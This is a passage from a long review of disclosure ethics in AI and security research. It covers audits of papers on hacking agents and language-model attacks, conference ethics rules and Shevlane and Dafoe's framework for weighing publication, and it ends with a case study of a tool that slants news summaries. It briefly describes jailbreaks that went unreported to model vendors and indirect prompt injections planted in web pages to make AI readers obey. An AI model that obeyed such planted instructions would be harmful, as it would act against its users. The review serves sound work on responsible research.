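Alotaibi and Ahmed's survey, published in June, gathers fifty papers about one family of attacks and defences. They call this "net beneficial because the work surveyed is already public". A survey selects, orders and links existing material, as a recombining tool does, so the tool's makers could use almost the same argument.

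The two authors say, however, that collecting the papers gives "a clearer map of the area", and that this is more useful to people who defend, test or regulate models than to attackers. Their justification therefore requires the collection to be valuable to the first group and nearly redundant for attackers. As precautions, they described how attacks are designed without reproducing harmful prompts, model outputs or attack code, and listed open questions about evaluation and defence before questions about building stronger attacks.

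Some of the researchers Alotaibi and Ahmed surveyed published their code, some delayed its release, and some added a disclosure statement. Alotaibi and Ahmed decline to say who was right, though they would like a more uniform norm. They suggest that anyone who builds on the survey consider contacting model providers before releasing an attack, especially one that works on commercial systems.

Owiredu-Ashley's statement uses "nothing new" in place of the advance warning that Wan and colleagues gave. Under this approach, authors warn the vendor before publishing only if their method is new. The makers of a tool that only recombines existing sources can nearly always say that their material is familiar. If that excuses them from warning anyone, they skip the one step of responsible disclosure in which someone outside the research team learns of the work before the public does.

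### How the two audits worked

Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language-processing systems. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for security terms and collected 60 papers from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They left the words "attack" and "defense" out of the search to avoid influencing the results. They looked for a discussion of ethics in each paper, first in the sections most likely to contain one and then in the rest of the text. They also searched for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company" to find any mention of warning a vendor.

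In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers published since 2023 on hacking agents, which are language models that carry out attacks on computer systems with little or no human help. They found 35 of the papers in a database of published research and the other 19, mostly work that had appeared only as preprints, by following citations to two early papers. They scored each paper on eleven points, drawn mainly from conference rules and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. One author did the coding, two language models repeated it as a check, and both authors reviewed every disagreement.

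### Acknowledging harm and reducing it

Of the 80 language-processing papers, 41 (51 percent) did not discuss ethics at all. Thirty-seven percent mentioned that somebody might misuse the work. Researchers who wrote about defences were the most likely to say that their work carried no risk, and one group called misuse impossible. Another group warned that attackers could study its defence to learn how to get around it.

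These figures are low, but may be no worse than those for security research in general. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues searched the papers that the four leading security conferences accepted in 2024 and found ethics-related terms in only 22.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods, and because security conferences also publish a lot of work, such as cryptographic theory, that may raise no ethical question in its authors' view.

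The hacking-agent papers mentioned the danger more often. Thirty-one of the 54 (57 percent) acknowledged dual use, but only eight (15 percent) reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted a countermeasure as concrete if it involved telling the responsible company about a flaw or jailbreak, restricting access to the tool, or giving defenders advice specific to attackers who use language models. Including general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, raises the share to 33 percent.

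Happe and Cito write that "safeguards commonly protect the experiment, not the public". 91 percent of the papers explained how the researchers kept the agent from damaging their own test environment, for example by isolating it from other computers.

The size of this gap depends on how one counts the many authors who did not say whether they had released their code, some of whom may have kept it private as a precaution. Happe and Cito calculated the most charitable case, which assumes that all of them did so, that general advice counts as a countermeasure, and that anyone who protected a test environment also understood the wider danger. In that case, 96 percent recognised the danger and 70 percent did something about it.

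Of the papers that acknowledged dual use, 52 percent included at least general advice for defenders, compared with 9 percent of those that did not. For concrete countermeasures, the figures were 23 and 4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. A sentence about dual use is therefore a reasonable sign that the authors gave defenders some thought, but weak evidence that they offered concrete countermeasures.

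Even fewer papers, four of the 54, explicitly weighed harms against benefits and gave a reason for going ahead. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, found a similar lack when they reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Those papers focused on approval from ethics boards, protection of human participants and responsible disclosure.

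### Comparing the claims with the record

None of the 80 language-processing papers stated that its authors had told a vendor before publishing. Many of these researchers had no obvious vendor to tell, because they had trained the model themselves. Others used BERT or RoBERTa, older models that anyone can download. Lent and colleagues think these researchers could have reported to Google and Meta, which still distribute official versions, but acknowledge that disclosure may seem less applicable when nobody actively maintains a model. That reason does not apply to the papers on newer commercial models, such as OpenAI's, which did not mention a report either.

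The hacking-agent researchers usually did have a vendor to notify. Nine of the 54 papers described jailbreaking a model, and none of those nine mentioned telling the company that provided it. The habit goes back to the two early papers from which Happe and Cito traced citations, one of them their own. They suggest that researchers see a jailbreak as a by-product of the work rather than something to report. In three other papers, researchers said they had contacted a model provider about dangerous abilities they had observed.

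**Withholding details.** The hacking-agent papers divide as follows.

| Release of the tool | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code published | 21 | 39% |
| Attack prompts published, but not the full code | 6 | 11% |
| Code withheld or access restricted for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Not mentioned | 23 | 43% |

Authors who published code or prompts acknowledged dual use more often than those who did not (70 percent versus 44 percent). They may feel more need to justify a release, or people who think about misuse may also value openness. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

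The audits also judge code release in opposite ways. Lent and colleagues found no usable code for 36 percent of the papers they audited and counted this as a failing, because defenders have to rebuild the attack before they can test against it. Happe and Cito counted published code as a risk, because attackers can use it directly.

Every hacking-agent paper named somebody who would benefit from it. The most common stated benefit, in 72 percent, was that the tool would make up for a shortage of professional security testers or make such testing more widely available. Only 15 percent said that it would prepare defenders. Some advice for defenders appeared in 31 percent, and 7 percent gave advice specific to defending against attackers who use language models.

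Only one of the 54 papers reported a new software flaw, and its authors told the vendor. Happe and Cito marked coordinated disclosure as "not applicable" for the other 53 because they had no new flaw to report. They describe most of the tools as industrialising existing attacks. A whole line of research can therefore satisfy the usual disclosure rule without its authors contacting a vendor. In their own ethics statement, Happe and Cito also claim that their study involves "no new offensive capability".

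Both audits record what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. An author who emailed a company but left that out of the paper looks the same as one who never contacted it. Happe and Cito therefore treat a missing item as a gap in reporting, without accusing anyone of misconduct. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also point out that published ethics sections omit many of the discussions that authors may have had. Audits can also overstate disclosure, because an auditor can't easily tell whether a company that received an advance copy ever read it.

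Lent and colleagues feared that papers outside peer-reviewed venues might be substantially worse than their sample. The other audit does not support this. Its preprints discussed ethics and misuse about one and a half times as often as its published papers, although the difference was not statistically significant. The preprints also included code or prompts more often (68 percent versus 40 percent).

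### What conferences required in 2026

Since 2025, USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, has required every paper to discuss ethics. The change surprised many authors. According to Hantke and colleagues, the conference rejected over 20 percent of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the ethics section was missing. In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX "encouraged" authors to consider everyone the research might affect, and for the August 2026 conference it "expected" them to.

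Under its 2026 rules, USENIX requires an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". Authors must identify the stakeholders, meaning all the people and organisations the work may affect, from the research team to society at large. For each stakeholder, they describe the possible effects of doing the research and of publishing it. They then list the harms they have reduced and those that remain, and explain why they decided to do the research and to publish it. Authors may use a different method if they justify it. The organisers can reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing or inadequate. The final published version must also include the appendix.

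Several of these rules apply directly to the stock claims. Authors must report a flaw to whoever is responsible for it as soon as they find it, unless they can make a convincing case for waiting, and they must say whom they told and what came of it. They may not rely on precedent. USENIX answers "No!" to the question of whether following a procedure from past work is enough, because circumstances differ and what was once ethical may not be now. It also tells authors not to make a decision first and then look for an argument to support it, and says that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

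Withholding details now needs a justification too. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share code and data, and the conference can withdraw its acceptance of a paper if they refuse. The USENIX call allows exceptions if authors explain them. One of its examples, keeping an attack method out of circulation "before defenses are deployed", assumes that somebody is building a defence.

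Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. In the table, "conditional" means that a conference only encourages the item or asks for it in certain cases.

| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | CCS | NDSS | EuroS&P | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Yes | Yes | Conditional | Conditional | No | No |
| Stakeholder analysis | Yes | No | Conditional | No | No | No |
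| Harms and benefits | Yes | Conditional | Conditional | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steps to reduce harm | Yes | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | No | No |
| Possible misuse | Conditional | No | Conditional | No | No | No |
| Telling vendors about flaws | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | No | No |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers over ethics, but EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. CCS refers authors to the USENIX rules for details. None of the six requires every author to discuss misuse. The sources disagree about whether IEEE S&P requires an ethics section. Hantke and colleagues, whose collection of conference rules runs through 2025, name USENIX Security as the only leading conference that requires one.

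### Better statements or longer ones?

Compulsory ethics sections make some researchers think about ethics. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, half senior and half junior, and more than half said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. One reported thinking more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference. A compulsory section also reaches people who would otherwise skip it. Hantke and colleagues quote the argument that the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) likewise suggests that weak ethics sections may come from a lack of awareness.

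In the same interviews, two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared the rules to strict password policies, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Another thought the problem would go away as reviewers sent back poor statements. Twenty interviews can't show how common copying is, and people who volunteer to talk about ethics probably care about it more than most.

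Happe and Cito expect the gap between recognising harm and reducing it to remain under the new rules. Authors can satisfy most of these rules by describing stakeholders and possible harms. An experiment in an isolated laboratory usually needs no ethics review, and a tool that automates known attacks involves no new flaw to disclose. Even under the USENIX rule on reducing harm, authors can list a harm as unmitigated and proceed. Happe and Cito would rather conferences ask "what concrete steps prevent it, and what residual harm is accepted?"

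Longer boilerplate therefore seems likely wherever a description is enough. Two of the USENIX requirements are harder to meet with borrowed text because the answers differ from paper to paper. Authors must say whom they told and what resulted, and why they decided to publish. Explaining the decision to publish would be a real change for hacking-agent research, where researchers had weighed the question and explained their decision in only four of 54 papers. Much will depend on reviewers, who are inconsistent. One researcher whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

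The rules also cover only security conferences, while the 80 papers in Lent and colleagues' audit appeared at language-processing venues. The rules don't bind anyone who only posts a paper online.

The USENIX rules could well cover a paper about a recombining tool, because USENIX lists misinformation and the manipulation of information among the conference's topics. Such a paper might have no software flaw to report, so the rule on telling vendors would not apply. It would still need a stakeholder analysis, which covers anyone the work might harm, whether or not a patch could help them. For a tool like the Out-of-Context Summarizer, those people would include the readers of a slanted summary and the journalist whose sentences it uses.

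## When does publishing research help defenders more than attackers?

USENIX now requires authors to explain why they decided to publish, but a good explanation needs a way to weigh how much a paper helps defenders against how much it helps attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe offer the security value of disclosure, which is the harm that publication prevents minus the harm that it enables. This value can be negative, and whether positive or negative, it is larger when the stakes are higher. For example, a flaw in Facebook matters more than the same flaw in a small website.

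### What attackers gain

Publication gives attackers nothing if they would have had the knowledge without it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Attackers may discover a method themselves or learn it from each other, as they seem to have done with master-key locks. In these systems, each tenant's key opens one door and the caretaker's key opens all of them. Blaze warned in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) that anyone with a single tenant's key and access to its lock could work out the master key. The attack took a metal file, fewer than ten blank keys and usually fewer than fifty tries. Several people then told Blaze that locksmiths and criminals had been passing down this attack, or similar ones, as folklore.

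Publishing research helps attackers who lack the knowledge only if they can understand and apply it. Some never read research or can't follow it. Others understand a paper but lack the other resources they need to apply it. A working program for breaking into a server may be enough on its own, whereas a paper on enriching uranium is little use without an industrial plant.

Attackers can sometimes use research meant for defence. The security company BitDefender released a tool that unlocked files encrypted by DarkSide, a gang that held victims' data to ransom. According to Kenna Security's *How a Private Dust-Up Over Publicizing Exploits Became Very Public*, the release prompted the gang to find and fix the weakness in its software, so later victims could no longer use the tool.

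### What defenders gain

The benefit to defenders also depends on whether they would have had the information without publication. According to *Locks and Full Disclosure* on Schneier on Security, the master-key trick was over a century old, but the customers who bought these locks had not known about it. Blaze's warning therefore mainly informed the people at risk. On a large social network, publication may instead inform mainly attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that Facebook employs many AI researchers, who are more likely than most attackers to discover a new method themselves.

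Defenders also need time and skill to apply what they read. When somebody publishes an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), defenders can study it and write a detection rule, which describes the traces an attack leaves in a computer's logs. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) found that, across 33 flaws, the exploit had been public for a median of 22 days before anyone published a rule.

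The next factor is how many people will start looking for a solution once they hear of the problem. AI security may have too few. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted the papers cited in surveys of the field and found that most surveys cited more attacks than defences. One survey, on inferring private data from models, cited 45 attacks and six defences. Citations are only a rough guide to effort, but these counts suggest that publishing an attack doesn't reliably lead people to work on a defence.

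Even a large defensive effort fails if no good solution exists. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of drones attacking an oil facility. A drone can approach from many directions and hit many points, so guards cannot simply block its path.

Finally, a solution has to reach the people who need it. The owner of a website can change its code once and protect every visitor, but replacing locks means sending someone to each building. The time required varies a lot even within software. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) reports that organisations fixed half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but needed roughly 900 days for Linux and SAP.

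### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use an idea but not to have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the Goldilocks zone. Suppose three attackers have the following chances of being able to use a new method.

| Attacker | If someone publishes it | If nobody publishes it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
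| Competent programmer | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Leading expert | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

These figures are invented, but they show why considering only the most capable attacker can be misleading. A state intelligence service might well have found the method anyway, but many less capable groups would not have.

Which attackers gain most from publication depends on the kind of knowledge. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could make the discovery. The expert in the table would have almost no chance of finding it alone, and would gain more from publication than anyone else. In the "script kiddie" case, named after slang for unskilled hackers who run other people's programs, almost anyone can use the knowledge, so publication would raise the novice's chances from zero to nearly 100 percent.

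An AI paper may contain several kinds of knowledge. A new scientific idea mostly helps strong researchers who were close to finding it themselves. Code mostly helps weaker programmers, because stronger ones could rebuild it from the paper. A trained model helps people who could not afford the computing power to train one.

AI assistance is changing which attackers benefit from published research. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that novices used AI to build malicious tools with limited success, while skilled users achieved far more. But after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk users stand out for how well they orchestrate an attack rather than for their technical ability. Both findings suggest that more novices can now apply published work. Skilled attackers, meanwhile, may need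 publications less. Google's analysts believe that a criminal group used AI to help develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such case they had identified, according to *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026).

### One paper or the whole field?

Attackers might also get the knowledge from another research group's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave this out of the calculation, along with the similar argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

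Their rule is meant for situations in which, for example, five groups find the same dangerous method and each decides that withholding it is pointless because the other four will publish. All five then publish, although they might all have preferred that nobody did. The argument that a paper adds only a little can go wrong in a similar way, since ten such papers may together amount to a complete method.

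For the same reason, they recommend judging a line of research by where it is heading. One objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. Within the year, Grover and Salesforce's CTRL had begun to solve that problem by letting users specify details such as an article's title.

Other researchers would judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) developed this approach for large general-purpose models that anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, examines the risk and then the defences that exist without the release, presents evidence of any added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states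 the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats a model's added risk as minimal if the model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But it also warns that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what was available before, and that a comparison at release can't settle how much harm will follow, because users may later retrain the model and weaken its protections.

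Marginal risk is the better guide to what a single decision will change. A researcher who withholds a method that four other groups are about to publish gives up the credit without protecting anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is better suited to setting a norm, which works only if enough people follow it. Their question also seems more convincing as a reply to "someone else will publish this" than to "this is already public", because the other four groups can follow a norm and wait, but a norm can't change what attackers have already read.

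### Software, locks, viruses and bombs

Shevlane and Dafoe use their framework to explain why some fields are more secretive than others. Their examples and Blaze's account support a rough comparison, although Shevlane and Dafoe don't score the fields.

| Knowledge | Would attackers get it anyway? | Is there a good defence? | Is the defence easy to spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Often | Usually a patch, within weeks | Yes, often by automatic update |
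| Master-key flaw | Some already had it | Mainly giving up master keys | No, someone must change each lock |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Less often, as scientific discoveries are harder | For some viruses | Depends on the vaccine or treatment |
| Nuclear weapons engineering, 1960s | Not easily | No | There is little to spread |

Nuclear engineering is the clearest case for secrecy. Publishing it in the 1960s would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities without helping either to protect its own. A blueprint for a centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. (Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that the spread of nuclear weapons can also deter attacks.)

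The master-key flaw is harder to judge. Criminals already had the method and customers did not, which favours publication, but the lack of a cheap fix counts against it. Blaze first circulated the details quietly among locksmiths, police and security specialists, and went public after seeing some evidence that they had reached the criminal underground. Locksmiths still called the publication irresponsible. Even without a patch, customers benefited because they could stop buying master-key systems or split a building's system into several smaller ones.

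### Social vulnerabilities

Software flaws compare well in the table because they are easy to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe's main argument about AI is that its misuse often exploits social vulnerabilities instead, meaning weaknesses in how people trust, read or communicate. AI is prone to this because it automates activities that normally require a human, such as speaking and writing.

In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice. That habit is useful almost all the time, and no software update can remove it. Telling the public to be more suspicious may also lead people to stop believing things that are true.

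Some social weaknesses have practical remedies. For example, a company can tell its staff to ring back on a known number before sending money. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that technical, institutional or behavioural solutions will counter many kinds of misuse, but they claim that social weaknesses are harder to fix on average, partly because each company has to adopt such a rule and each employee has to remember it.

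Software that could reliably recognise and block AI activity would avoid much of this trouble, but an attacker who has the detector can use it to discard whatever it would catch. When Grover's developers discarded the fake articles that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Even an accurate detector may be impractical. Catching an AI imitation of a chief executive, for example, might mean monitoring private calls, paying for a great deal of computing, and interrupting ordinary conversations with false alarms.

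Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They don't estimate the fraction, and they call their analysis preliminary. The analysis covers only security, and mainly deliberate misuse. Open publication has other benefits, including scientific progress, economic growth and some public insight into what AI laboratories are doing. A paper could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

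### Do published exploits lead to attacks?

Records of real attacks provide a check on Shevlane and Dafoe's favourable view of software disclosure. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared attacks after full disclosure with attacks after more limited disclosure, using 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 firms, according to their article for LSE Business Review. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. They inferred that full disclosure also sped up the defences. The effect on attacks was larger in periods with many new flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff.

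The evidence on releasing a working exploit before the patch is less favourable. Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security found that attacks began 98 days earlier on average when this happened. Organisations also took longer to fix these flaws, 63 days compared with 53, and detection signatures arrived later. This contradicts the argument that early release pushes defenders to act, although some of the flaws may have been slow to fix for the same reasons their patches were late.

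In the same data, 6.5 percent of flaws had public exploit code, 3.7 percent had been used in attacks, and 1.3 percent were in both groups. Attackers therefore used about a fifth of the flaws with public code and under 3 percent of the others. Publication may not have caused all of this difference, because attackers and the researchers who write exploits are probably both drawn to flaws in popular software. Attackers can also do without public code. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that about two thirds of the exploitations observed in companies had no known published code, though many attacks don't need any.

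Patches can also attract attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, followed by a gradual decline.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) suggests that attackers can't use everything defenders disclose. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms and organisations early access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws, so that they could search their own and open-source software. Relative to other large firms outside China that did not have the model, the number of participants' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number they disclosed. But the number that attackers used within three months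 stayed at about 6.5 a month.

Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws they expect to bring the best return. This fits earlier research summarised by Luca Allodi and co-authors, in which attacks on the web used only about 100 of 50,000 reported flaws. Mosk's figures can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. They also concern firms that were fixing their own products, so they are weak evidence about the effects of publishing an attack that nobody can fix.

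All these studies depend on knowing when attacks began, and the public records are poor. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. Most of the dates showed only when a catalogue had listed the flaw, which could be years after the attacks started. In their first measurement, 40 percent of the supposed attack dates were the dates when someone published an exploit. Using that data to test whether attacks follow publication would be circular, because it often counts publication itself as the start of an attack.

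### Have attackers taken up AI research?

There is much less evidence about published AI research, and what exists suggests that attackers have often ignored that research. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) looked back at adversarial examples, which are images or other inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them. Researchers had studied these for more than a decade, and one early paper had over 18,000 citations. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case of criminals using the mathematically calculated kind to cause harm, and people who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as masks.

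Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt a technique if it cuts costs, reaches more victims, requires little skill or gets past existing defences. AI-written phishing emails seemed to meet these criteria, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because writing the emails was never the difficult part. Those figures are old, and Cisco Talos describes attackers' use of AI in 2026 as "exploding". However, that is evidence that attackers use AI products, not that they use methods from research papers.

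Google came closer to testing whether attackers use published papers when it searched an archive of the public web for indirect prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a web page so that an AI system reading the page will obey them. Most were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A few tried to steal data, but Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious examples increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google searched for known patterns and missed most social media, so it could have overlooked more sophisticated attacks.

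Counts of AI-powered malware can overstate attackers' interest in research. When Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, sorted samples of such malware, the largest category was demonstration code published to illustrate a technique. Some of the ransomware directed payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the security company ESET at first mistook a New York University prototype for criminal ransomware. The researchers had uploaded it to a malware-scanning site without clearly marking it as theirs.

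Attackers do use published hacking tools. Intezer's *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), which traced code shared between public tools and malware, reported that more and more groups were relying on open-source projects. The researchers searched millions of malware samples for matching code, according to PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*. The most popular projects were programs that control a victim's computer remotely and libraries that insert code into a running program's memory. Attackers can use such tools with little extra work, so the contrast with adversarial examples fits Shevlane and Dafoe's emphasis on application capacity.

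Nearly all this evidence comes from attacks on computers, which leave logs and malware samples that researchers can count. A troll who learns from a paper how to slant a news summary leaves neither, so a lack of recorded cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

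## Did the Out-of-Context Summarizer pass its authors' disclosure test?

Jachim and colleagues applied Shevlane and Dafoe's framework to their own tool. They concluded that publishing it would help attackers slightly more than defenders, acknowledged this "offensive bias", and published it anyway. Their candour is unusual in the field, since the audit of hacking-agent papers found that few researchers weigh harms against benefits at all.

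Their conclusion rests largely on the claim that attackers could easily have had the method without the paper. That claim makes publication look less harmful but also less useful, because defenders could have had the method too.

### Why the standard statement didn't fit

The same group had relied on standard disclosure statements a year earlier. *WikipediaBot* (2020) describes a program for running many automated accounts that make subtly misleading edits to Wikipedia. The researchers tested it only on an isolated system, gave the details to Wikipedia's security team before writing the paper, and argued that exposing the method would help moderators.

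Later that year, two of the Summarizer's three authors worked on *TrollHunter [Evader]* (2020), which presents a program that detects trolling tweets and another that rewords tweets so that the detector misses them. They saw less risk in an attacker taking the method from their paper than in one developing something similar independently. They also expected moderators to benefit from knowing about the trick. They wrote that responsible disclosure would mean contacting Twitter if they moved on to full-scale tests.

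In 2021 they attacked this kind of reasoning as boilerplate. Their first objection is that nobody can patch readers' trust. Wikipedia's editors can reverse a bad edit, but the Summarizer exploits people's willingness to believe accurate sentences from a real newspaper, and people need that willingness to learn anything from the news.

Moderation is the closest thing to a patch, but Jachim and colleagues objected that it runs into the limits of free speech and can backfire. Every sentence in a slanted summary comes from a published article, so a moderator could object only to which sentences were selected. Their detector in an earlier paper, *TrollHunter [Evader]*, caught 69.8 percent of trolling tweets, and they warned that users might see excessive control and censorship if a platform often suspended the wrong accounts.

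They also pointed out that people are both the attackers and the victims. Someone who believes a slanted summary may repost it in good faith, and the next reader gets it from a friend. This makes it hard to warn potential victims without also informing future trolls, since a public warning about the tool would reach both.

Researchers may have someone to notify about a misuse method even when no patch exists. *MAWSEO* (2023) presents a method for planting covert promotion in wiki articles. The researchers reported it to the Wikimedia Foundation. The moderators thanked them but replied that no tool can prevent every bad edit and that Wikipedia remains open for anyone to edit.

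### What each side gains

Jachim and colleagues argued that attackers would have the knowledge anyway, because they could easily build the tool from common techniques. This seems right, as the Summarizer consists of a web scraper, word counts and a standard classifier. Jachim and colleagues added that quoting out of context is an old practice. Quoting accurately but in a way that changes the meaning is called contextomy. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) cites research from 2006 that already called it a "common spin tactic" among reporters.

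Jachim and colleagues answered that attackers could apply the research knowing only the idea. A competent programmer who hears that a classifier can steer a summariser doesn't need their formula. This raises the estimated harm, because it means leaving details out of the paper would protect few people.

Defenders also need only the idea, but they can do less with it. Jachim and colleagues expected remedies to be slow and uncertain. A troll needs only one working copy of the tool, but a defender has to find a remedy and then get platforms or readers to adopt it, which would account for the slight bias towards offence.

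They mentioned adapting a fake-text detector as a possible remedy, although they call the tool's output "undetectable" in their introduction. The detector would need substantial changes, because copied sentences lack the statistical traces that Grover's detector relied on. It could instead look for the unresolved references that the Summarizer leaves, but a careful troll could delete those by hand.

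Copied sentences are easy to find if the original article is available, but judging whether the selection misleads is difficult. Song and colleagues built a detector for headline quotes that distort what a speaker meant, but they left out every quote that matched the article word for word, because simple text matching could handle those. The Summarizer's sentences all match word for word, so this detector doesn't cover them.

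### The easy route

In their abstract, Jachim and colleagues say that their tool "could fairly pass the 'adversarial disclosure' test" because it summarises valid sources instead of writing fake text. They say that they did not take the "easy route" of dismissing the question of disclosure in a paragraph. A researcher taking that route could argue that the debates over GPT-2 and Grover were about invented text, whereas the Summarizer invents nothing and anyone can check its sentences against the original.

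The route is easy because it involves checking only where the words come from, but the harm depends on what readers end up believing. For example, a disclosure test that checks only for invented text would pass the misleading, shortened CDC advice on vaccines.

Still, their answer about attackers comes close to the easy route. They argue that the techniques are common and the practice is old, which are both versions of the "nothing new" claim, though they don't argue that the sentences are already public.

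### What "already known" does to the balance

Publishing a method that everyone already knows does little harm, but it also warns nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe note that where there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, "sounding the alarm will be redundant". Jachim and colleagues accept that this applies to their own paper, which they say does not sound the alarm.

A simple calculation shows how the two effects interact. Let *B* be the harm that publication would prevent if no defender knew the method, and *H* the harm it would enable if no attacker did. Suppose that a share *d* of defenders and a share *a* of attackers know it already, and that publication changes only what the others can do. Then

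security value = (1 − *d*) × *B* − (1 − *a*) × *H*

If the same share of each side already knows, the balance shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. In the invented figures below, *B* is 80 and *H* is 100, since remedies are slow.

| Defenders who already know | Attackers who already know | Harm prevented | Harm enabled | Security value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80 | 100 | −20 |
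| 90% | 90% | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| 60% | 90% | 32 | 10 | +22 |
| 90% | 60% | 8 | 40 | −32 |

The second row resembles the authors' conclusion that the effect is small and favours attackers. To get a positive value, the authors would need to show that attackers are more likely than defenders to know the method already, as in the third row. Saying that the techniques are common doesn't show this, because they are equally common for both sides.

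Part of their appeal to common techniques also conflicts with the framework. The framework lets authors consider whether an attacker could discover the tool independently, which includes assembling it from free software. But if the techniques are common because other researchers have published them, the authors are partly relying on the argument from existing literature, which Shevlane and Dafoe exclude. The two arguments are hard to separate in practice, since anyone who builds a classifier today depends on decades of publications.

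Dropping the excluded part would raise the estimate of harm and increase the offensive bias. Readers who find the exclusion too strict for already public techniques can reasonably accept the authors' lower estimate.

### Why publish anyway?

Shevlane and Dafoe allow that other benefits could outweigh a negative security value. The main benefit that Jachim and colleagues claim is that defenders will start to think about automated quotation out of context. But this is a security benefit, so it should already be part of the balance that came out slightly in the attackers' favour, and counting it again can't justify the decision.

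They also asserted this benefit without measuring it. They could have asked moderators or journalists whether they had ever considered that a program might do this, or tested whether people who knew about the tool were better at spotting its summaries.

Their other aim, to move the debate about misuse "beyond the boilerplate text of responsible disclosure", is a better reason under the framework. It is a contribution to research ethics, which the security balance doesn't count. Whether it outweighs a slight offensive bias is a matter of judgement and depends on somebody taking up the debate.

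### An old practice made automatic

The strongest reply on the authors' behalf is that knowing about a practice differs from knowing that a machine can do it quickly. Every press officer knows that a quotation can mislead, but far fewer may have realised that a program could process any article in seconds and slant it differently for each audience. Defenders who think of contextomy as slow manual work will plan for a few cases and may be unprepared for thousands.

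A study released in the same month shows what evidence for this reply could look like. In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) also started from an old trick that uses only genuine material, pairing a real photograph with the real caption of a different photograph. They asked whether a program could do the matching.

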